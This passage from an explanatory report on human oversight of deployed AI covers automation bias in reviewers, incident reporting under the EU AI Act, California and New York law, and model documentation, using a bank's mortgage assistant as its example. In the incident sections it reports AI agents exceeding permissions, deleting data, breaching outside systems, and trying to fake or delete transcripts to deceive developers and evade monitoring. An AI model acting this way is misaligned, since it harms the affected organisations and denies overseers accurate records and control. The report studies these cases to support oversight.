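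epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out with no edits at all. In roughly another quarter of cases, then, a doctor changed something in the draft but didn't fix the error.

The simulation was small and involved no real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few AI drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. They may have been more careful because the patients were real, but the simulation shows that people can edit a draft without catching its errors.

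Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians on dermatology questions. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI answers led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. The samples are small, and the researchers didn't assign the supporting sources at random. Still, the finding is a warning for the bank, whose assistant can cite a real eligibility rule but apply it to the wrong income.

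Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The study used images, so the figures may not carry over to text.

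Training in AI doesn't reliably protect reviewers from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other also learned how it worked. The second group found the assistant easier to use but left more grammatical errors in their letters. The effect may not be stable, since it went in the opposite direction in a pilot with eight people.

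The design of the review screen can also affect whether reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If the bank's reviewers can approve with one click but have to fill in a form to reject, the form will discourage rejections.

Two experiments suggest ways to improve human review. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases, three of which came with a seriously wrong ChatGPT recommendation. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because it saw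 both the accuracy figure and the signal, the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental load. Participants found it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed, but this reduced over-reliance less. The bank could ask its reviewers about assumptions too, with questions such as "Whose income does this recommendation assume?"

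### Planted errors as a routine test

The bank can use the researchers' method on its own staff by adding some answers with known errors to every reviewer's queue each month and counting how many the reviewer catches. The errors should resemble those that harm customers, such as a wrong income or a missing referral. Reviewers should know that the bank runs these tests but not which answers are planted, and the software must keep planted answers from reaching customers.

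One month's result gives only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors scores 70%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If ten reviewers together catch 140 of 200, the range for the team narrows to about 63% to 76%.

The planted errors also shouldn't be too common. Errors appeared in 4 of 18 drafts in the Biro study and in half the cases in the traffic-light trial. Reviewers who see errors that often probably stay more alert than they would in ordinary work.

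The bank can use the catch rate to estimate what share of failures its whole process catches. If an automated judge flags 80% of real failures and reviewers catch a third of those, as the doctors did, the process catches only about 27% of failures. Loan officers may do better than the doctors, but the bank won't know until it tests them.

### What a review record contains

Suppose a loan officer reviewed the September 3 conversation after the customer complained. The record could look like this:

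| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and reviewer | Request 7f31; loan officer 18; September 21, 2026, 10:12 |
| What the reviewer saw | Question, answer, calculator input of €4,200, eligibility rules version 31, passage 12; not the system prompt |
| Decision | Answer rejected |
| Reason | Wrong input: the assistant counted the partner's income, but the customer is buying alone |
| Edits | Highest affordable payment changed from €1,470 to €840; both versions kept |
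| Time spent | 9 minutes with the case open |
| Escalation | Sent to the risk and compliance team at 10:24 |

The second field matters because a reviewer can't catch an error that the screen doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a technical command but not its effect on the files. If the bank's reviewers had seen only the September 3 question and answer, they would have had to work out for themselves that €901 a month was too much for this customer.

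A review form can be quick to complete. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had doctors at a Californian health system check AI-drafted notes of patient visits for wrongly included details, omissions, made-up details and bias, and rate the severity of any error from 0 to 5. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, but most doctors completed fewer than the 20 reviews requested.

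### What approval and edit rates reveal

Rubber-stamping means approving answers without properly checking them. A high approval rate is suspicious only if it is too high for the assistant's error rate. Suppose a random sample shows that 3% of answers are wrong, and a reviewer approves 1,996 of 2,000. About 60 of the 2,000 were probably wrong, so the reviewer caught at most 4 of them, or about 7%. If only 0.2% of answers were wrong, the reviewer could have caught every wrong answer with those four rejections.

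*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring whether reviewers disagree with an agent less over time, flagging low-quality approvals and rotating people between tasks. Reviewers may disagree less because they are tired or because the agent has improved. If they also catch a smaller share of planted errors, fatigue is the likelier explanation.

Approval rates can also miss other forms of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often.

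Edit rates are even harder to interpret. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a note and left 15% of notes untouched. The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34%, although they had found no problems in any of the 26 notes they rated. They were probably adjusting style or adding detail. But a reviewer who corrects €4,200 to €2,400 fixes a serious error by changing one number. The bank should therefore use edit rates to choose which reviewers' work to check, then read the changes.

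### How many reviewers the bank needs

The assistant holds about 5,500 conversations a day. Suppose these contain 10,000 answers, filters flag 3% of them and each flagged answer takes two minutes to review:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 2\ \text{minutes} = 600\ \text{minutes} = 10\ \text{reviewer-hours}$$

If one person can do this work carefully for five hours a day, the bank needs two reviewers, plus cover for holidays and illness. The automated judge described earlier flagged 6% of conversations. At that rate the work would take 20 hours, nearly half of it spent on false alarms.

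Suppose a model update raises the share of flagged answers from 3% to 5%. The reviewers now receive 500 cases a day but have time for 300. After five days, 1,000 cases are waiting, which is more than three days' work. If the reviewers instead clear each day's cases in the same ten hours, they have 72 seconds per case rather than two minutes. The dashboard would then show no backlog, although the reviews would be less thorough.

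*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how human review can deteriorate. Repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. They then disengage, and may eventually lose the skills to judge the output at all. This decline can go unnoticed for a long time before a particular failure gets through. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers into approving something harmful.

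The bank should decide in advance what to do when the review queue grows. For instance, if any case has waited longer than a day, the bank could bring in more trained staff or switch off recommendations until the reviewers catch up. It could also flag fewer answers, but would then have to check a sample of those it no longer flags.

Letting people set general rules in advance also reduces the number of requests, but it may reduce protection too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with AI agents that tried to do more than they should. Participants who approved actions one at a time still allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were asked about. In an early sample of 94 participants, those who wrote their own rules had a block rate 25 percentage points lower than those who approved each action. Only 16 people in that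 sample wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### How a concern moves upward

The loan officer first sends the review record to the risk and compliance team. If customers are still receiving the same bad advice, the officer should also be able to pause recommendations without waiting for a manager. The team looks for similar cases, decides whether to restrict the assistant and records its reasons. It should tell the officer the outcome, since reviewers who never hear back may stop reporting. An officer who disagrees with the decision needs another way to escalate the case, such as through internal audit.

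The bank is the assistant's provider, so it must fix the income error itself. If the team suspects a change in the rented model, it can send the model's provider the request number and the evidence. For a high-risk system from another company, Article 26 would require the bank to inform that company, and Article 20 would require the company to investigate the causes immediately with the bank. A serious incident must also be reported to an authority, under separate rules on deadlines and content.

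### Legal protection for staff who report

Staff may fear for their jobs if they report a problem that managers would rather ignore. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 prohibits employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing people who report certain breaches of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act, and has applied since August 2, 2026.

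The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but doesn't have to be right. They can report internally or go straight to an authority. The directive protects people who go to the press only in narrower circumstances, for example if the authority failed to act in time. If an employer punishes someone after a report, the employer has to prove it had another reason.

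Companies with at least 50 workers, and many smaller financial firms, must provide an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

The protection depends on what the person reports. A loan officer who reports that the assistant never tells customers they are talking to AI is reporting a possible breach of Article 50. An officer who says only that the assistant gives poor advice may not be covered, unless the advice also appears to break financial or consumer law. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious safety risks, but not the staff of a bank that rents a model.

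## Reporting incidents to authorities

Once the loan officer's note reaches the risk and compliance team, the bank has to decide whether to report the September 3 recommendation to an authority. Under the AI Act, that depends on how the Act classifies the assistant and what kind of harm followed, so even very bad advice may not require a report.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

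- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses are not on the list of reportable incidents. If a loan officer notices a faulty credit score before anyone acts on it, the provider probably doesn't have to report the fault, though it still needs to fix it.

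The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives wrong classifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. Almost any fault can therefore qualify, so whether it must be reported depends on the harm it causes. Serious harm to health includes a stay in hospital or a serious psychological illness. The Commission would require reports of fundamental rights breaches only when they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, such as when a credit-scoring system excludes everyone with a name from a certain region.

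The Commission wants to spare authorities reports that call for no action. But the Act doesn't mention scale in this part of the definition, and guidance can't change the law, so a provider that ignores small breaches takes a risk.

The guidance is also late. The Act set a deadline of August 2, 2025, and the Commission opened a consultation on the draft that September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. The delay has done little damage, because the reporting duty probably has no practical effect yet.

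### How Article 73 works

Suppose that in March 2028 a lender discovers that a credit-scoring system it bought has been rejecting applicants from certain neighbourhoods. As the deployer, the lender must immediately inform the provider, and then the distributor and the authority. Under the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the lender takes over the provider's duties.

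The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. For a lender's scoring system, this is normally the financial supervisor. If the same company made both the scoring system and its underlying model, it reports to the EU's AI Office instead, according to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. It must report no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which covers certain breaches that harm people's collective interests in several member states. If the scoring system discriminated in the same way in three countries at once, the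 provider could have two days rather than 15.

A provider that doesn't yet know enough may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

The provider must inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the Commission's draft, such alterations include software updates, configuration changes, switching off monitoring tools and modifying log files. This requirement can conflict with the need to protect customers. If the mortgage assistant were a high-risk system, replacing version 14 of its system prompt might stop the bad advice, but it would also change what the authority needs to examine.

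The bank could switch off recommendations, store an exact copy of every component it controls, send an incomplete report and only then release a correction. It can't copy the rented model, so it should ask the model's provider to keep that version available.

### Incident duties for frontier models

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models specifies the deadlines in days. The Commission has published a reporting template. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

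California and New York use the term "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) have the same four categories:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
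- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than \$1 billion in damage. These laws therefore exclude nearly all harm from ordinary chatbots. They go further than the AI Act on deception, because a developer must report it even if nobody was harmed.

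| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; under the code, 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
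| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from establishing or reasonably believing that one occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority |

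The New York deadline, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), is harder to meet because a developer may have to report while its engineers are still working out what the model did.

### Deciding whether an output caused a harm

When a generative system gives advice, the harm usually depends on what a person does with it, such as whether a customer pays a reservation fee after reading a recommendation. Under the Commission's draft, a fault caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Indirect effects count, for example when a wrong scan analysis leads a doctor to misdiagnose a patient. Reasonably foreseeable misuse also counts, but unexpected misuse does not.

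The draft gives an example of indirect causation in which a scoring system wrongly flags a person as unreliable and a lender then refuses them a loan. The causal link is clear, but a refused loan counts as a harm under Article 3(49) only if it breaches fundamental rights, and under the draft's narrow interpretation a single refusal would not be enough. A lender that read only the example might report every mistaken refusal. AFME (2025), an association of financial firms, answered no when the Commission asked whether respondents agreed with the draft's examples of indirect causation.

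The logs show what a customer read, but not what the customer would have done after reading something else. With many customers, the bank can estimate this by comparing groups. Suppose 8% of customers who received an unaffordable recommendation lost a reservation fee, compared with 5% of similar customers who received good advice. The share of the losses that the bad advice explains is:

$$\frac{0.08 - 0.05}{0.08} = 37.5\%$$

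On this simple estimate, the advice probably did not cause a given customer's loss. The bank could therefore dismiss every case individually, even though the assistant had caused about three extra losses for every 100 customers it misled. An individual case would pass the test only if bad advice more than doubled the rate of losses. An authority that wants to hear about such problems should therefore ask for figures on the whole group and check that the two groups are similar.

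### Three cases

**Wrong mortgage advice.** The bank's assistant is probably not high-risk, so Article 73 doesn't apply. Even if it did, and the customer had lost a €2,000 reservation fee, the loss would fit poorly with the Commission's test for serious harm to property, which is mainly whether damage has made something unusable for its purpose. Banks must already report major technology-related incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, so the draft limits their reports under Article 73 to breaches of fundamental rights. Bad advice to one customer is not a large-scale breach of those rights, but the answer could change if the bank found that the assistant made this mistake mostly with customers of one nationality.

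Suppose a man dies by suicide after weeks of conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. Such a chatbot is not usually high-risk under the EU AI Act, so even a death may not have to be reported under Article 73. The model's provider may have to report it under Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk. The American definitions probably don't cover the case, since a single death is far below the catastrophic threshold and the developer had not lost control of the model in any ordinary sense.

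If the chatbot were high-risk, its provider would have to report as soon as it suspected a causal relationship. The timing of a conversation alone is weak evidence. The suspicion would be much stronger if the log recorded that a filter had detected suicidal thoughts and the chatbot had then encouraged them. But the provider can't tell from the log what else was happening in the man's life, and it may never learn of his death unless his family or a journalist gets in touch.

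Suppose an AI agent doing routine maintenance deletes a company's customer records. If staff restore them from a backup the same afternoon, there is probably no serious incident. If there is no backup, the type of organisation matters, because the Commission's draft lists the permanent loss of patient data, civil registries or financial transactions as signs that a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible. A hospital's records fit that description better than an online shop's. If nobody knows after two days whether the records can be recovered, the draft calls for an initial report.

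Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and most maintenance agents are not high-risk. The GDPR is more likely to require a report, because losing personal data can be a data breach even if nobody stole it. The company then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the loss is unlikely to put people at risk.

### A model report for the mortgage case

The American laws require an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. An authority needs more information to check what the company reports. The bank has no duty to report the September 3 case under the AI Act, but it could inform its supervisor voluntarily. The table shows what it might send, with invented details, and the records it would use.

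| Item | The bank's initial report, September 24, 2026 | Supporting records |
|---|---|---|
| System | Mortgage assistant; model "large-2026-06", system prompt 14, eligibility rules 31, calculator 6 | Log entry for request 7f31, audit trail |
| Event | On September 3 at 14:07, the assistant added a partner's income to the customer's and recommended a mortgage the customer could not afford | Log entry, gateway's copy |
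| When the bank became aware | Complaint received September 17; error confirmed September 21 | Complaint file, loan officer's review |
| Harm | Customer lost a €2,000 reservation fee | Receipt, letter from the seller |
| Causal link | Likely; the customer paid two days after the recommendation and cited it to the seller | Receipt, customer's emails |
| Other customers | 41 conversations with a similar mismatch so far; search continues | Stored calls to the calculator |
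| Measures | Recommendations switched off on September 21; all components under the bank's control preserved; no correction released yet | Audit trail |
| Still unknown | Whether the model changed before September 3 | Request to the model's provider |

The report includes both dates on which the bank may have become aware of the incident. Under Article 73, a 15-day period would end on October 2 if it started with the complaint and on October 6 if it started with the loan officer's finding. A cautious provider would use the earlier date. The bank could also report how often the assistant gave a wrong answer when asked the same question repeatedly. This would be evidence of a fault in the assistant, but not that the fault made this customer pay.

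### The OECD framework and public databases

Authorities can combine reports from different countries only if the reports describe incidents in a similar way. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common reporting framework in February 2025. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as the harm, the people affected and the system involved. The framework is voluntary, and the Commission wants its own reporting rules to match it where possible.

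The OECD calls an event an "AI incident" if it has caused harm and an "AI hazard" if it could have. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than the EU's because it also includes serious harm to communities and serious breaches of labour or intellectual property law.

The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases from news coverage. The AI Incident Database, a separate non-profit project, accepts submissions from the public, and editors check them. Testers can use both to find out what kinds of failure occur. The bank's testers, for example, could search them for bad financial advice and turn the cases into test questions. Neither source can be used to work out how often failures occur, because journalists report only some of them and nobody knows how many conversations went well. The mortgage case would probably appear in neither unless the customer went to a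 newspaper.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California followed that September. The paper also notes that existing proposals have conflicting goals. For instance, a system meant to help companies learn from each other's mistakes might promise confidentiality, while one meant to hold them responsible might publish their names.

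### What authorities had received by late 2026

The best-known disclosure concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had breached its systems, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena use the case to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements.

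OpenAI also informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. Other lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all. The strongest argument for reporting under California's definition would be that the agents tried to fake or delete transcripts. This would count only if it amounted to deceiving the developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it is debatable whether it did.

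Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office found the voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Anthropic's case involved a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The voluntary documents had evidently left out some basic facts, since the Commission still had to ask for the number of incidents.

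The Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

Official statistics don't exist yet. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later.

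### Under-reporting, duplicate duties and confidentiality

Companies have reasons to underreport incidents. They decide whether their own products caused harm, and a report may lead to an investigation. An authority that receives no reports can't tell whether no incidents occurred or companies failed to report them. It can look for missing reports by comparing those it has with customer complaints, lawsuits and the public databases. California and New York also accept reports from members of the public.

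Other companies may have to report the same event several times. An energy company that loses control of an AI system might have to send an early warning within 24 hours under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. If personal data is involved, the GDPR's 72-hour deadline also applies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of digital products have also had to report severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The Commission has promised to clarify how these duties fit together. Meanwhile, a company can keep one file on each incident, use it for every report and work to the earliest deadline.

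California and New York can allow developers to follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each report.

Most of these reports will stay secret because both states exempt them from public records laws. In California, legislators and the governor may see them, but their copies may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The annual reports will contain only anonymised totals, and with so few frontier developers, any detailed description could identify the company.

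Keeping incident reports confidential makes sense while a security flaw is unfixed, and companies may be franker if they don't expect their reports to appear in the press. But confidentiality keeps useful warnings from other organisations. If another bank had reported the same income error with the same rented model in August, the mortgage assistant's engineers would probably not have heard about it before September 3.

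## What is published about models and systems

The mortgage assistant's engineers could read what the model's provider had published, but not another bank's confidential incident report. Published documents like these describe a model or system in general, so they are most useful before a purchase or release and rarely explain a particular answer.

### The main kinds of document

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with specification sheets. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards soon afterwards, which include test results for different groups of people. System cards came later and are meant to cover the rest of the system as well as the model, although developers also use the name for documents that mostly describe a model.

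| Document | Contents | What the bank could learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Origin, contents and collection of a dataset | Whether a set of test questions came from real customers | How a model trained on the data behaves |
| Model card | A model's purpose, test results and known limits | How well the model does arithmetic | How it works with the bank's calculator |
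| System card | A product's tests and safeguards | Which attacks got past the safeguards | What happened in one conversation |
| Technical documentation for authorities | Detailed design, tests and risk management | Usually nothing about a supplier's system, because it is confidential | Whether the authority has read it |
| Summary for downstream companies, which build on a model | Capabilities, limits and technical instructions | Known weaknesses to test for | Most details of the training |
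| Periodic transparency report | Totals for a period, such as accounts closed for misuse | How often the provider enforces its rules | Whether a particular decision was right |

The term "transparency report" can be confusing, because California's SB 53 uses it for a document that a developer publishes when it releases a model.

### NIST's draft templates

In July 2026 NIST published the first public draft of AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It describes what documentation can affect, such as trust, release speed and the risk of misuse, gives advice on writing and maintaining documents, and provides one template for datasets and another for models. The draft is voluntary, and its requirements apply only to organisations that claim to conform. NIST took comments until September 16 and plans to propose the final text to a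 standards body, which could still change it.

| Field | Dataset template | Model template |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors, such as name and version | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Not included |
| Design | Not included | Optional |
| Training | Not included | Optional |
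| Evaluation | Optional | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Optional |
| Governance, meaning the policies the provider followed | Recommended | Recommended |

The templates standardise where information appears more than how much providers publish. They require only the identifying field, so a page with little more than a model's name and version number could conform. A provider that includes test results must put them in the evaluation field.

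Stricter rules can go in a profile, a supplement for a particular industry or use. NIST's default profile for models also requires a short description, a version identifier for the document itself, any planned retirement date and, if outsiders can use the model, its licence terms, but it still only recommends test results. The default profile requires a risk analysis for a dataset that has caused publicly documented harm but only recommends one for such a model, even though a bank is more likely to read the model's document. Anyone may write a profile, so a group of banks could write one that requires test results and ask suppliers to follow it.

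The templates do not yet cover whole systems. Like Sun and colleagues, Amironesei and Dunietz count only the architecture and parameters as the model, which excludes even the filters that a provider supplies with it. They say that the literature on documenting systems is too limited for a standard to build on, and that they found no principled reason to include filters but not other components. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, had asked for clearer guidance on systems in its comments on NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

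For the mortgage assistant, this omits the system prompt, the eligibility rules, the calculator, the filters and the steps for approving a change. If the bank had written a system document stating that the output filter uses whatever income the model sends to the calculator, a careful reader might have noticed that one wrong figure could defeat both, as happened on September 3. The bank can describe these parts in the additional fields the templates allow, but another bank would probably describe them differently.

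### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company earned one point for each indicator on which it gave adequate public information. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the possible points on average. They earned 25% for data on usage, 26% for the computing power used in training and 29% for the model's impact.

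| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

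The last row makes the second row harder to interpret, because a model can score above its actual ability if its training data included the test questions.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the change from 2024 to 2025 as a decline in transparency, but the two years are hard to compare because 55 of the 2025 indicators were new, only 9 were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several stricter. Some of the decline was real, as when AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own report, down from 74% a year earlier.

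The gap between IBM and xAI is easier to interpret because both faced the same questions in the same year. It suggests that companies have considerable choice in what they publish. But the index measures disclosure, not model safety, and a company can earn some points by stating that it lacks certain information and naming who holds it.

Companies that let anyone download their models are often as secretive about training data as companies that don't. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. But Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's parameters, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible.

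Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements for whole products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They searched for 45 pieces of public information about each of 30 widely used AI agents, as of the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and across the 30 agents they found nothing in 135 of 240 cases. Safety information was missing in 66% of cases for business agents, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products. Only four agents had their own system card. Developers published no results from internal safety tests for 25 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

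Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a business customer may receive documents that the public can't see. Still, they identify a problem that a contract may not solve. When a company builds an agent on another company's platform, the platform's developer doesn't know every use and the customer can't inspect the model. The same is true of the mortgage assistant, so neither the bank nor the model's provider could fully describe it alone.

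### What California and the EU require companies to publish

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information, and no authority has to approve a model before release. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this a "very light-touch approach". When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements by including all the information in a system card.

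Large developers must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must explain how the company deals with catastrophic risks, protects unreleased model parameters and governs its own use of frontier models. The opening summary of *SB 53* mentions a separate Californian law that requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation about their training data.

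Under the EU's rules, more information goes to authorities and business customers than to the public. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the AI Office's template. The voluntary code of practice adds a standard form for documenting the model. Signatories give the form to the AI Office on request and pass the relevant parts to companies that build on the model. The code encourages signatories to publish the form but doesn't require it. If a model poses systemic risk, signatories send the AI Office a full safety report. They publish a summary if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

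The bank builds on a model, so it can ask for the information meant for companies that do this. Signatories should normally supply that information within 14 days, and it would probably be more useful to the bank than the public summary.

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, published in July 2025, predates SB 53 but covers much of what the law now requires. Staufer and colleagues list its tests on cyberattacks, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which all overlap with the law's catastrophic risks. The card also covers made-up statements, fairness and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report on made-up statements or fairness, though these are far more likely to harm a mortgage customer than catastrophic risks are. OpenAI would still need a separate summary of training content to comply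 with the EU's rules.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report only for a new or substantially modified model, so a developer could probably launch a new agent on an existing model without publishing another. The agent's tools and permissions might create risks that the original report did not cover.

### Documents that go out of date

A system can change faster than staff update its documentation. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that adding detail worsens this problem because there is more to update. They suggest dividing a document into parts that staff can replace separately, and including the date of the last update for any information gathered after release. The bank could keep its description of the assistant on one page and its test results and known problems on another.

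NIST's default profile gives the model and its document separate version identifiers because the document may need correcting when the model hasn't changed. Suppose the provider published version 1 of its document for "large-2026-06" in June, then added in October that the model sometimes confuses two people's incomes. The bank approved version 14 of its system prompt in August. If the provider overwrote the old page, the bank could not show what the document contained in August. The bank should therefore save a dated copy of every document it relies on and record the copy's hash in its audit trail.

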